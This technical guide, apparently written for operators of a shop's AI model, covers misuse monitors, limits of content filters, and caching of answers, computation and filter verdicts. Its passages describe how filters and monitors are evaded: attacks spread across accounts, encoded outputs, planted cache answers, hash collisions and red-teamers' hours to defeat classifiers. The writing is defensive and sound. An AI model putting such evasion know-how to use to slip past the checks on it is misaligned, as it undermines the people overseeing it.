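Monitoring the accumulated conversation may give much worse results. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor inspected the accumulated conversation after every turn in 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended with the model's safeguards defeated. It flagged 12.1% of those and 15.1% of the others, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely than an unflagged one to have ended with the safeguards defeated. Detection was probably worse than in Pramod and colleagues' study because the harm lay in a framing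 built up across polite messages, whereas their agents eventually took an openly harmful step. A high detection rate on one kind of conversation is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work on another.

If the shop's 100,000 daily responses belong to 20,000 conversations, a 10% limit on false alarms would allow up to 2,000 harmless conversations to trigger an alarm each day. That is tolerable if an alarm only sends the next answer to a slower, more accurate check, but not if it ends the conversation.

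### Across sessions and accounts

If a user closes a chat and continues the next day, most monitors no longer take the earlier messages into account. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) propose storing up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and giving them to a classifier with each new one. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The stored requests raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Llama Guard they had trained on such requests. The method adds one model call per request, and false alarms still rise sharply when a user's history consists mostly of harmless requests.

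Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, store a checklist instead of text. Experts first list the components of each kind of harm. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and records which components they supplied, as a row of ones and zeros v. The user's record V combines all the sessions with a logical "or":

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

Each component counts once, however often it appears, and the system flags the user when V contains a preset share of the components for any one harm. The model reads each session only once, much as a stateful classifier reads each token once.

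On 336 test cases, judging each session alone caught 44.6% of the harmful users. A compressed history of each user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and the checklist caught 75.0%, so most of the gain comes from having any memory. Adding harmless sessions barely affected any of the detectors in Isak and Dressman's test, although they argue that such sessions obscure the signs of harm in a compressed history. Their test with repeated messages favours the checklist more clearly. When they copied one session's messages until there were 25 times as many, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while the checklist's fell from 73% to 66%. However, the compressed history's recall was 71% when there were 15 times as many messages, so chance plays a large part in these figures.

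The checklist's precision works out to about 95%. If half of the test cases were harmful, it flagged about 3.6% of the harmless users. At that rate, if one user in a thousand were harmful, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The list also covers only harms described in advance, and the study tested two. Because a one in V never changes back to zero, a loyal customer's record can only grow more suspicious over time, so the shop would have to let entries expire.

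None of this works if the requests come from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group similar requests from all users as they arrive. Their system scores how suspicious each request is and turns it into an embedding, which lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. It compares the embedding with the centre of each group, which takes much less computation than comparing it with every past request. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant excerpts together.

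With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks and interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same interruption rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. It added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any one of its harmful requests, so some attackers had already obtained part of what they wanted before they were caught. The team says the method helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

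### The privacy cost of remembering

Each step up in detection requires the service to keep more data about its users. Pramod and colleagues write, "A monitor is a surveillance mechanism over user interactions." A conversation monitor needs only the text already on the customer's screen, and the service can delete its copy when the customer leaves. Memory across sessions requires a stable identity. To follow people who switch accounts, Isak and Dressman suggest investigating links through payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or IP addresses, some of which a household or an office may share. The grouping system goes further because it stores excerpts from many users' conversations, and its assessment of one person may depend partly on what strangers wrote.

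A checklist is less intrusive to store than a transcript but harder to contest. A reviewer who sees only ones and zeros can't tell whether a customer asked about fuel for a camping stove or for something dangerous. Keeping the relevant excerpts for a short, fixed period seems a reasonable compromise.

A shop that sells heaters probably only needs to monitor each conversation separately. Its customers reveal when they sleep and when they are away from home, and a permanent record of that could do more harm than the rare misuse it might catch. A company whose model can help with weapons or hacking has a much stronger case for keeping records across conversations.

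### Limits in principle, and the reply

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments that no filter based on a text's meaning can be complete, however good its classifier. It defines a filter as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to the set P of permitted texts and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one.

First, model output may include computer programs, and a filter may need to judge what a program does. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

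Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible encoding a user asks for, and that an encoded text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it. Suppose that P, the set of permitted texts, contains some texts but not all. Then some encoding g turns a forbidden text q into a permitted text p. The user may be able to decode p to recover q, so p should have been forbidden too. Under these assumptions, the only consistent filters are those that permit everything or nothing.

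The third argument is that a user can collect permitted texts and combine them into a forbidden one. This applies even to filters that check only for fixed words, since a filter that checks each text separately can't detect what the texts form together. A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), shows a related result: under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or outputs can require an infeasible amount of computation.

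The proofs are sound, but the second depends on a very strict definition of what is forbidden. Under that definition, the shop would have to block "Yes, on the lowest setting" because two people might have agreed that it stands for something else. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the second result does not cover filters that read the question together with the answer, although the other two arguments still apply to those filters. A user who collects harmless pieces must already know how to put them together.

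An incomplete filter is still useful if it makes misuse harder and reduces the harm that gets through. There is some evidence that filters do this. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two techniques for disguising content to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, so people who evade the filter this way get worse answers. Four testers' methods defeated Anthropic's earlier system on every target question, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Only one method did so against the classifier that reads the whole conversation, and it took 100 hours. The testers estimated these hours themselves, and a determined group can spend 100 hours, so the extra work deters some people but only delays others.

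Most of the shop's violations involve no adversary. The filter is meant to protect customers who trust the assistant's advice, and someone who decodes a disguised answer is unlikely to be misled by it. Secrets are different, because a disguised card number is as useful to a thief as a plain one. For secrets, the shop can follow Glukhov and colleagues' main recommendation, which is to treat filtering as a security problem and use established tools such as access control. If the shop never gives its assistant other customers' card numbers, the assistant can't reveal them in any encoding or in any number of pieces.

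## Check cached answers when they are stored and when they are served

A quarter of the shop's deliveries come from its response cache, and a better detector does not help with these if the gateway sends them before the filter runs. When a new question matches a stored one, the gateway usually sends the stored answer and skips any remaining steps. If one customer asks about a heater at ten and another asks a matching question at eleven, the second receives a copy of the first customer's filtered answer, which nothing has checked since.

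### What five gateways do with a hit

API7's *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (2026) describes how cached answers can bypass moderation in API7 Gateway. The gateway runs its plug-ins in order of priority, and by default the cache runs before the plug-ins for three outside moderation services. When a request matches a stored answer, the cache returns that answer before any of the three services can check the request or the response.

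An upgrade introduced part of this gap. In version 3.10.2, the plug-in for Amazon's moderation service checked every request before the cache lookup. Version 3.10.3, which API7 released in July 2026, made the plug-in more precise by having it read the decoded prompt instead of the raw JSON. But it also moved the plug-in to priority 1031, which runs after the cache at 1035. Operators who upgraded therefore lost the Amazon check on every request that hits the cache.

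The usual remedy is to put guardrails that must inspect every request before the cache. Zuplo, another gateway vendor, recommends this in *AI Gateway Semantic Cache Policy* because a cache hit returns immediately and later inbound policies (steps that process the incoming request) do not run. This is good advice for filters that read the question, but an output filter has to run after the lookup, on whatever text the lookup returns, because there is no answer to read before then. Zuplo's *Semantic cache* says more broadly that no entry after the cache in the chain runs on a hit, but it doesn't name output filters.

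Apigee, Google's gateway, has separate flows for requests and responses. Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies* puts the cache lookup in the request flow and the storage of new answers in the response flow. Google Cloud's *SanitizeModelResponse policy* describes the output filter, which sends the model's response to a service called Model Armor and by default returns an error if Model Armor finds a violation. If the filter runs before the storage step, the error should keep blocked answers out of the cache. When the cache has a matching answer, Google Cloud states only that the cached response returns to the client, and neither guide mentions whether the filter checks it first. An operator can check by looking for the header `Cached-Content: true`, which Apigee adds to cached responses, and the variable `requestSentToModelArmor`, which it sets when it calls the filter.

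Kong's documentation does not state whether its response guard checks answers served from its semantic cache. The guard has priority 782, according to Kong's *AI Semantic Response Guard*, and the cache has priority 765. Kong's *Plugin Ordering Reference* lists the highest number first, so the guard seems to come before the cache. However, Kong's *AI Semantic Response Guard Policy* describes the guard as buffering and checking the full response from the model, and the model produces no response when the answer comes from the cache. Reordering the plug-ins can't settle the matter either, because Kong applies its ordering setting only to the access phase, in which the gateway processes the request.

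The two plug-ins may also interfere with each other. The response guard now turns on buffering, and Kong once fixed a bug that made the cache abort streamed requests whenever another plug-in did that.

| Gateway | Documented behaviour on a hit | Does the output filter check the stored answer? |
|---|---|---|
| API7 Gateway 3.10.3 | Returns before the moderation plug-ins | No, in the default order |
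| Zuplo | Later inbound policies do not run | Not stated |
| Apigee | Returns the cached response to the client | Not stated |
| Kong | Returns or streams the stored response | Not stated |
| AISIX 1.11.0 | Returns the stored response without calling the provider | Not stated |

API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* defines AISIX's output checks as covering "the upstream response before delivery". A cached answer was once an upstream response, so this wording could mean either that AISIX checks the answer again each time it is served from the cache or that it checks the answer only when it first arrives.

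The shop should mark every "not stated" in its inventory as unknown and run a test. It asks a question whose answer contains a harmless phrase, waits until the answer is in the cache, adds a rule that forbids the phrase, and asks again. If the phrase comes back in a response marked as a cache hit, the filter did not run. If the shop adds the rule before the answer is cached, the filter blocks the answer when the model writes it, the answer never enters the cache, and the test passes even if the gateway does not filter hits.

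### What to store

A shop that masks card numbers in its answers to customers can cache either the model's raw text or the filtered text that the customer saw. Caching the raw text lets the shop apply new rules to the original later, or remove a mask it no longer wants. But the cache then holds the card numbers that the masks were meant to hide, and any cache hit that skips the filter releases them. The filtered text is the better choice, because if the shop later relaxes a rule, it loses only a cached answer that the model can write again.

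If a filter had to mask personal data in an answer, the answer is often not worth storing. An answer that contained a customer's card number, for example, probably also includes details of her order, and masking removes only the number. Google Cloud recommends using Model Armor to mark responses that contain sensitive information as non-cacheable.

The filter should attach an explicit "do not store" mark to anything it blocks, because the status code doesn't always show that an answer was blocked. *Semantic Cache*, from the gateway maker Traefik, stores only responses with status 200 (success), and Zuplo also leaves out empty and filtered ones. Checking the status works when the filter blocks with an error, as the filters in Apigee and Kong do. But if the filter replaces the answer with a polite refusal and reports success, the cache stores the refusal. If the block was a false alarm, everyone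 who asks that question is then refused until the entry expires.

According to Apache APISIX's *ai-cache*, the open-source gateway stores a streamed answer only after it receives the event that marks the end of the stream. If the customer disconnects, or the stream exceeds a limit on time or size, the gateway stores nothing. This prevents it from serving an incomplete answer, such as heater advice that broke off before the warning.

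An answer can appear complete without having passed the filter. Under asynchronous filtering, the last verdict can arrive after the text ends. A filter that stops a stream may also send a block message and close the stream normally, which causes the cache to store the truncated text as a finished answer. The safest rule is to store the answer as pending and serve it only after a verdict on the whole text has arrived.

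On a cache hit, Apache APISIX sends the stored stream all at once rather than at its original pace. An asynchronous filter therefore cannot stop the text before the customer receives all of it. But the full text is available before it is sent, so the filter can check it whole instead of in chunks.

Apache APISIX and Traefik both store streamed and whole answers in separate cache entries. The same heater advice can therefore be cached twice, and each copy needs its own safety verdict.

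### When to check: the arithmetic

Suppose the shop's 25,000 daily hits come from 5,000 entries, an average of five customers per entry, and each entry expires after 24 hours.

| When the filter runs | Extra checks | Delay on a hit | After a new rule at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| On storage only | None, if it checked the answer before the first delivery | None | The cache can serve banned content until the next noon |
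| On every hit | 25,000 a day | 0.3 seconds | The rule applies at once |
| On storage, and again if the policy version has changed | At most 5,000 per change | 0.3 seconds, on the first hit after a change | The rule applies at once |

Checking answers only when they are stored takes almost no compute, but the verdicts go out of date. If the shop bans advice on a recalled heater at noon, an answer stored at 11:59 can still be served until 11:59 the next day. Suppose the heater gets 250 hits a day, with hits and storage times spread evenly. The old entries expire gradually over the next 24 hours, so about 125 customers still receive the banned advice.

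A lifetime of 24 hours is realistic, as it is the default for semantic entries in both API7 Gateway and Apache APISIX. Exact entries expire after an hour by default, but shortening that lifetime may not help. API7 warns that a semantic hit can copy the old answer into the exact cache. If the copy gets a new one-hour lifetime, the gateway can serve the answer for nearly 25 hours.

Checking every hit takes 7,500 seconds of classifier time a day, a little over two hours. Most of these checks repeat earlier ones. A classifier with fixed settings will return the same result if the text, question and rules have not changed, so if it missed a violation when the answer was stored, it will miss it five more times.

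The shop can avoid the repetition by storing the verdict and its policy version with each answer. On a hit, the server then follows four steps:

1. Read the current policy version.
2. If the entry carries that version and the verdict is "allow", serve it.
3. Otherwise run the filter on the stored answer and save the new verdict with the version from step 1.
4. Serve the answer if it passes. If it fails, treat the request as a miss and let the model write a new answer.

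The server has to save the rules version it read before the check began. If the rules change while the classifier is running and the server saves the newer version number, the entry will appear to have passed rules it was never checked against.

After a policy change, this takes at most 5,000 checks, or 25 minutes of classifier time. In practice it takes fewer, because entries that nobody requests again expire unchecked. The number of checks also never exceeds the number of hits, however often the shop changes its rules.

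API7's *Response Caching* describes a simpler mechanism in AISIX, a counter called `purge_generation`. When an operator increases it, each gateway server stops serving entries from earlier generations as soon as it receives the new configuration. The operator must never remove the counter afterwards, because doing so resets it to zero and can make old entries reachable again.

API7 recommends this after a change to the system prompt or the model, and it works equally well after a change to the filter's rules, but it also discards safe answers along with the banned ones. If an average answer has 1,000 characters and takes five seconds to write, replacing all 5,000 takes nearly seven hours of model time, while rechecking them takes 25 minutes. That is tolerable if a shop changes its rules twice a year, but not if it changes them every day.

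Whichever method it uses, the shop should make the check on storage stricter than the check on release. At the shop's usual rates, five of the day's 5,000 entries contain a violation, and the classifier lets one into the cache about every four days. That entry may reach five customers, or hundreds if it answers a popular question. A slower, stricter check before storage delays nobody, since the first customer already has the answer. Wrongly rejecting a harmless entry at that point only causes a cache miss. Rejecting 10% of harmless entries would send about 2,500 more requests a day to the model, but no customer would see a refusal because of it.

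### What the key and the entry must hold

A versioned verdict records that a text passed certain rules, but not whether it suits the person asking now, so checking only the version misses any change of context. The cache key, which is the set of details a gateway compares to decide whether two requests may share an answer, has to prevent answers from being reused in the wrong context.

Alibaba Cloud's *ai cache* uses the content of the most recent message as its default key. If a customer who has been discussing an oil radiator asks, "Can I leave it on overnight?", and another who has been discussing a fan heater for a nursery types the same words, the keys match and the second customer gets advice about the radiator. Checking the policy version would not prevent this, because no rule has changed. The semantic caches of Zuplo and Apache APISIX also use only the customer's newest message by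 default.

| Held in | Detail | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Tenant or customer group | One customer's order details reach another |
| Key | System instructions | An answer written for repair technicians reaches the public |
| Key | Audience setting | A child's account gets an answer approved for adults |
| Key | Model and its settings | Answers from a replaced model stay in use |
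| Key | Earlier messages that affect the answer | "It" refers to a different heater |
| Entry | Policy version | An old verdict appears current |
| Entry | Verdict | An unchecked answer appears approved |

Default settings supply only some of these. AISIX keeps cache entries private to each API key, the credential with which an application identifies itself. This separates one business from another, but not the shop's customers if its server uses a single API key for all of them. Sharing cached answers is useful for general heater advice, but for questions about orders the shop should add the customer's identity to the cache key or bypass the cache. Apache APISIX isolates routes by default but not the consumers who share one, and its documentation warns that a cached answer could then reach the wrong tenant.

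Vendors disagree about system instructions. Microsoft recommends removing them before its Azure gateway compares two prompts, and Apache APISIX leaves them out of the comparison by default. Zuplo includes them and also requires them to match exactly. If every request begins with the same two pages of instructions, including them in the similarity score makes all requests look alike. But the instructions still determine what the model answers, so the shop can leave them out of the score and separately require them to match exactly. In Azure, it could use the `vary-by` setting, which divides the cache by any value the operator chooses, such as a short fingerprint of the instructions.

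The audience setting is easy to leave out of the cache key because apps often send it separately from the conversation. AISIX does not include request headers in its key, so if the shop's app marks a child's account in a header, children and adults share cache entries. API7 Gateway and Apache APISIX let the operator add such a value to the key.

A cache can also mix up answers from different models. When several models share one name, AISIX uses that name in the cache key rather than identifying the model that generated the answer. An answer from a fallback model can therefore stay in the cache long after the usual model has recovered.

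None of these gateways lists the output filter's policy version as part of its default key. KoreShield, a small filter vendor, includes it in an example key, but for stored scan results rather than answers. If the shop puts the version in an answer's key, every rule change makes all the old entries unreachable, which has the same effect as purging them. If it stores the version in the entry instead, the server can check the old answer again. The entry should also hold the classifier's score. Then, if the shop only lowers its blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the server can compare the stored score with the new threshold without rerunning the classifier.

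### A similar question may need a different answer

Even with a complete key, a semantic cache still serves stored answers to new questions. Microsoft warns that its semantic cache can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe for the current request". For example, if a filter approved "Yes, on the lowest setting" as advice about a radiator, that check does not show that the same answer is safe for a question about a fan heater in a nursery.

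A stricter similarity threshold doesn't reliably separate the two cases. In an example from Apache APISIX, "Can you explain what Apache APISIX is?" scores 0.9487 against "What is Apache APISIX?". The plug-in's default threshold is 0.95, so it would reject this plain paraphrase. Lowering the threshold to accept more paraphrases would also let in more unsafe answers, as Pan and colleagues found. API7 recommends choosing the threshold with a test set that includes negations and changed names, dates and permissions. The shop would add pairs such as "with a timer" and "without a timer".

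Thresholds also use different scales. Zuplo's default tolerance of 0.2 accepts any similarity of at least 0.8. A lower number is also stricter in Azure, where Microsoft suggests starting at 0.05 and warns of mismatches above 0.2. In Apache APISIX a higher number is stricter, so copying its 0.95 to Azure would make the cache match almost any question.

The filter can catch some of these cases if it checks the new question and the stored answer together on every semantic hit. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's 25,000 hits are semantic and the rest are exact matches under a complete key. The shop then needs 10,000 checks a day, plus at most 5,000 after a policy change, which is still well below the 25,000 needed to check every hit. But a safety classifier tests whether an answer is harmful, not whether it fits the question, so it will pass a harmless answer about the wrong product. It may also miss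 the danger of using a fan heater in a nursery.

### LaCache: compare the answers as well as the questions

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second comparison that addresses this mismatch. The goal is to stop attackers from planting answers in a shared semantic cache that other people's questions then retrieve.

LaCache first compares the new question with the stored one, like any semantic cache. If they match, a model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and LaCache compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored answer. It serves the stored answer only if the two openings are also similar. Otherwise the main model answers the question, reusing as much of the new opening as it can.

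The method comes with a guarantee that depends on two assumptions. Let y be the genuine answer to the new question, y* the stored wrong answer, d the distance between two texts in meaning, and n the length of the shorter answer in tokens. Let yₖ and y*ₖ be the first k tokens of each. The first assumption is that the wrong answer differs clearly from the genuine one:

d(y, y*) > δ / C, with C between 0 and 1

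where δ is a distance beyond which the comparison rarely takes two texts for a match. The second is that the openings preserve enough of this difference:

d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > εⁿ⁻ᵏ · d(y, y*), with ε between 0 and 1

Together they give d(yₖ, y*ₖ) > εⁿ⁻ᵏ · δ / C. The right-hand side is at least δ when εⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ C, so the openings differ enough to be distinguished. If p is the highest probability that two texts more than δ apart still match, LaCache detects the wrong answer with probability at least 1 − p. In tests on 500 random pairs of questions, p was zero.

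The second assumption is demanding for long answers. If the shorter answer has 250 tokens, k is 20 and C is 0.5, then ε must be at least 0.997. Liang and colleagues found that the openings were, on average, 93% to 101% as far apart as the full answers. But they could measure this only where both answers were longer than 20 tokens, which was less than half of their pairs. In the rest, the opening was the whole of at least one answer. The guarantee is therefore better supported for short replies than for the shop's comparison of six heaters.

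The team tested LaCache with two language models and two embedding models. In the main tests, the cache served 79% to 95% of the planted answers without a defence and 0% to 4% with LaCache. One other type of attack succeeded 14% of the time. When attackers knew about LaCache and tried to evade it, at most 4 of 200 attempts succeeded. The check is much weaker against stored answers that begin correctly and turn harmful later, where 17% of attempts succeeded. Twenty tokens are only about 80 characters, so an answer can easily turn harmful after them.

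The second check lowers the hit rate. With the default models, the cache recognised 93% of harmless paraphrases, compared with 100% without the check. In the worst combination, the rate fell from 95% to 85%. Liang and colleagues state that LaCache preserves over 90% of the cache's usefulness, but in that combination it kept 89% of the hits.

Each lookahead takes about 69 milliseconds if a small model writes the opening, and 109 if the main model does. The team estimates that LaCache retains 73% to 97% of an ordinary semantic cache's savings in computing costs. With the small model, the lookahead would add a combined wait of about 11 minutes a day across the shop's 10,000 semantic hits. If those hits resemble the paraphrases in the test, about 700 would become misses, and those customers would wait for the model to write a new answer.

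LaCache is less certain to help with the nursery, because the harmless pairs in the main tests were true paraphrases, not near misses. The check compares embeddings, which may be similar for two short texts about heaters even when they disagree, as a fresh answer that begins "No, never leave a fan heater on" does with "Yes, on the lowest setting". The shop should test LaCache on its own near-miss pairs before relying on it.

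LaCache also can't enforce a new rule. After the recall, the model may still recommend the recalled heater because nobody has retrained it. The newly generated opening then matches the stored one, and LaCache serves the stored answer. Only a verdict under the current policy version would block that answer.

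## Handle caches of model computation and of filter verdicts

Besides finished answers, a service may cache the model's intermediate computation and the filter's decisions. A prefix cache stores only the computation, so the model still generates every answer and the output filter still checks it. A verdict cache stores the decisions, and on a hit, the service reuses a stored decision instead of running the filter. If the cache key omits something that affects the decision, the service can release an answer that the filter would have blocked.

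### How a prefix cache works

Every request to the shop's assistant begins with the same instructions, say 2,000 tokens long. Without a cache, the model would process them again for each of its 70,000 text answers a day, or 140 million tokens in all.

Each layer of the model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token i, the layer compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to i, and uses the results to weight their values:

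output(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i

Here w(i, j) is proportional to exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d), where d is the length of a key, and the weights add up to 1. The sum never includes later tokens, so the keys and values of a prompt's opening don't depend on what follows, and the service can compute them once and reuse them.

OpenAI stores these keys and values rather than the text, and reuses them only if the whole opening of a new prompt matches. The model then processes the rest of the prompt and generates a new response. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* likewise states that caching does not affect how the model generates its output.

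vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, looks for matches in blocks. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's contents and the hash of the block before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), tokens in block n, extra values)

vLLM hashes each block of tokens together with the previous block's hash and extra values that identify anything else that affects the computation, such as an attached image. Two blocks therefore match only if everything before them matches too. If two prompts share only their first 10 tokens and a block holds four, vLLM reuses the computation for the first eight, which fill two blocks.

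Suppose the shop edits its instructions at token 1,500 to mention the recalled heater. With blocks of 16 tokens, the first 93 blocks still match and the model recomputes the other 32, so nobody has to purge the cache. A new filter rule doesn't require a purge either, because the filter checks each new answer under the current rules. Cache entries also expire. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, and OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models.

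A request runs faster if its opening is already in the prefix cache, so response times may reveal that another customer sent the same text. No output filter can detect such a leak. vLLM lets an application add a salt, a value that goes into the first block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt share cache entries. OpenAI offers separate cache keys for the same purpose.

vLLM describes salting as protection "without compromising performance", which is true only within a group that shares a salt. If the shop used a new salt for each of its 20,000 daily conversations, the model would process the instructions at least 20,000 times, or 40 million tokens. That is probably not worthwhile for questions about heaters, but it may be for a service whose customers upload contracts or medical records.

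### When the wrong computation matches

If two different openings get the same hash (a collision), the model answers one customer using another customer's context. The output filter still runs, but it gets no indication that the context was wrong. It may pass a harmless-looking answer about the wrong heater, or one that includes details of a stranger's order. The vLLM project fixed two such bugs in 2025.

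The first vulnerability is CVE-2025-25183. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces it to Python's built-in hash function, which since Python 3.12 has returned a predictable constant for `None`, Python's empty value. This made vLLM's hashes easier to predict, so someone who knew which prompts were in use could deliberately cause a collision. vLLM 0.7.2 starts the hashes from a value that differs on each run. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists no workaround, so operators of older versions have to upgrade.

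Accidental collisions were never a major concern. OSV estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 prompts with an average length of 300. This is consistent with a 64-bit hash, where 15 million stored values out of 2⁶⁴ possible ones give each lookup about a one in 1.2 trillion chance of a collision. At OSV's estimated rate, a shop handling 70,000 requests a day would see one collision about every 39,000 years on average.

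The fix in vLLM 0.7.2 makes hash collisions hard to predict, but they can still happen. OSV lists a stronger hash function, such as SHA-256, as the best remedy, though it is somewhat slower and uses somewhat more memory. vLLM has used SHA-256 by default since version 0.11. It still offers a faster function that is not cryptographically secure, but warns that a collision could leak private information when several tenants share a server. A gateway that serves many businesses should keep SHA-256.

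CVE-2025-46722 is a flaw in how vLLM hashed images. vLLM replaces each image in the prompt with identical placeholder tokens, so only the image's hash distinguishes one picture from another. According to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), vLLM computed that hash from the raw pixel data and left out the width, height and colour mode. A picture of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 could therefore have the same hash, and the model could answer a question about one using the other. Video had the same problem, but audio did not because vLLM always loaded it as a single row of numbers.

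Ordinary photographs will hardly ever collide like this by accident, though blank ones can. The advisory warns that someone could construct two images with different meanings and the same hash. MITRE's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025) lists versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.9.0 as affected, and classifies the flaw as "Incomplete Comparison with Missing Factors". Using SHA-256 would not have helped, because any hash function returns the same result for the same input. OSV recommends including the dimensions, colour mode, format and other metadata in the hash input, such as the palette that maps pixel values to colours.

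If the shop runs vLLM itself, it needs version 0.9.0 or later to have both repairs. It should also check the server that runs its filter. NVIDIA's *Caching Instructions and Prompts* describes a prefix cache that saves the company's checking models from processing their instructions on every call. A wrong match in such a cache could make the classifier judge an answer under the wrong instructions, and there may be no later check to catch the error.

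### How NeMo Guardrails reuses verdicts

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit also has a verdict cache, which operators can turn on separately for each of the models that check content safety, topic and attempts to bypass safeguards. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes an exact match "after removing whitespace", but the same page also says that the toolkit collapses runs of whitespace into single spaces. The code reference, *nemoguardrails.llm.cache.utils*, confirms this. Collapsing is safer because removing all spaces would make "not able" and "notable" look the same. However, it still treats a line break as a space, which can matter for code, where indentation may change what a program does.

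For an output check, the toolkit works in four steps:

1. It fills a template with the customer's latest message and the assistant's answer.
2. It collapses the whitespace and computes a SHA-256 hash of the completed prompt.
3. If the cache has an entry for that hash, it returns the stored verdict, which consists of "allowed" or not and a list of any policies violated.
4. Otherwise it calls the checking model and stores the result.

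The key rightly covers everything the checking model receives. NVIDIA's code also runs the model with almost no randomness, so a second call would nearly always return the same verdict. The cache therefore adds few errors, but it repeats the checker's. If a customer mentions a nursery in one message and asks "Can I leave it on overnight?" in the next, the template contains only the second message, so the verdict may be wrong with or without the cache. Adding the earlier message to the template fixes this and also adds the message to the key.

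A new policy usually changes the key too. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* shows that the content safety model receives its policy as part of the prompt, so if the shop adds a rule about the recalled heater to that policy, every old entry stops matching. Replacing the checking model is riskier because the toolkit chooses a cache by the model's name, and the key contains only the prompt. If the shop installs a retrained classifier on its model server under the old name, the toolkit can keep returning the old classifier's verdicts.

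NVIDIA documents two ways that entries leave the cache. A restart clears all of them, and a full cache discards the ones customers use least. Old verdicts on the most popular answers therefore last longest. Each server also keeps its own cache, so after a partial restart one server may block an answer that another allows. NVIDIA suggests a shared store to raise the hit rate. That would remove the differences between servers, but restarting them would no longer clear old verdicts, so the shop would need to include the classifier's version in the key.

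### What a verdict key must contain

The easiest mistake is to leave the question out of the cache key, because an output filter seems to be about the answer. Suppose the shop's verdict cache uses only a hash of the answer as its key. At nine, a customer asks whether she can run an oil radiator while she reads in the living room. The assistant replies, "Yes, on the lowest setting." The filter allows the answer, and the cache stores "safe" under its hash.

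At ten, another customer asks whether he can dry a wet coat over a fan heater. The model mistakenly writes the same five words. The classifier would have blocked them as a reply to that question, but the server finds the hash in the cache and releases the answer. The policy has not changed since nine, so the log shows an up-to-date verdict. If the key included the question, the hashes would differ and the classifier would run.

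A verdict cache keyed on the answer alone would reuse verdicts mainly where they are least reliable, because short replies are the most likely to recur word for word and their meaning depends most on the question. "Yes, that's fine" may produce a cache hit every few minutes, while a 5,000-character comparison of heaters will hardly ever produce one.

The question is one of five things the key needs. The table compares NeMo Guardrails with the verdict cache in DefenseClaw, Cisco's gateway, which stores the decisions of its language model judge:

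| Part of the key | What can happen without it | NeMo Guardrails | DefenseClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | An answer with a dangerous ending gets the verdict on another with the same opening | Yes, except for extra whitespace | Yes |
| Question and relevant earlier messages | A reply approved for a radiator passes for a fan heater | Latest message only | Only if the judge's input includes them |
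| Policy version | Advice on a recalled heater keeps its old approval | Policy text, but not the classifier's version | Model name, with a counter that can void old entries |
| Direction, input or output | A name allowed in a customer's message passes in an answer | Through separate templates | Yes |
| Modality | The verdict on a caption passes for the picture | No separate field | No separate field |

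DefenseClaw invalidates old entries with a counter, as AISIX's response cache does, and entries also expire after 30 seconds by default. This short expiry limits how long an outdated verdict can be reused. However, the cache would save the shop very little work, because the shop sends about 35 responses in that time and few of them are identical.

If a service streams its output, the cache key for a verdict also needs to include whether the text was finished. A filter may pass "Yes, you can leave it on overnight" while the answer is still streaming, because the required fire warning could still follow, but it should reject the same text as a finished answer. If both checks share a key, the service reuses the earlier "safe" verdict and approves a finished answer that lacks the warning.

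The server should also hash the parts as separate fields, because if it joins them into one string, moving a sentence from the end of the question to the start of the answer leaves the key unchanged. For images, the content field needs everything that affects the picture's appearance. The omission in vLLM gave the model the wrong picture, but the same omission in a verdict cache would release an unchecked picture.

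A complete cache key makes hits rarer. The 87% hit rate in NVIDIA's sample log line comes from 20 hits and three misses that illustrate the format, so it doesn't indicate the rate in real traffic. If 10% of the shop's 70,000 fresh answers a day produced a hit, the cache would save 7,000 checks of 0.3 seconds, or 35 minutes of classifier time. Caching verdicts on repeated questions at the input filter would probably save more. If the server cannot determine whether an old verdict still applies, it should treat the request as a miss, which adds 0.3 seconds to the customer's wait.

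### The caches compared

| Cache | What it stores | Does a hit skip generation? | Does a hit skip the filter? | What should invalidate an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
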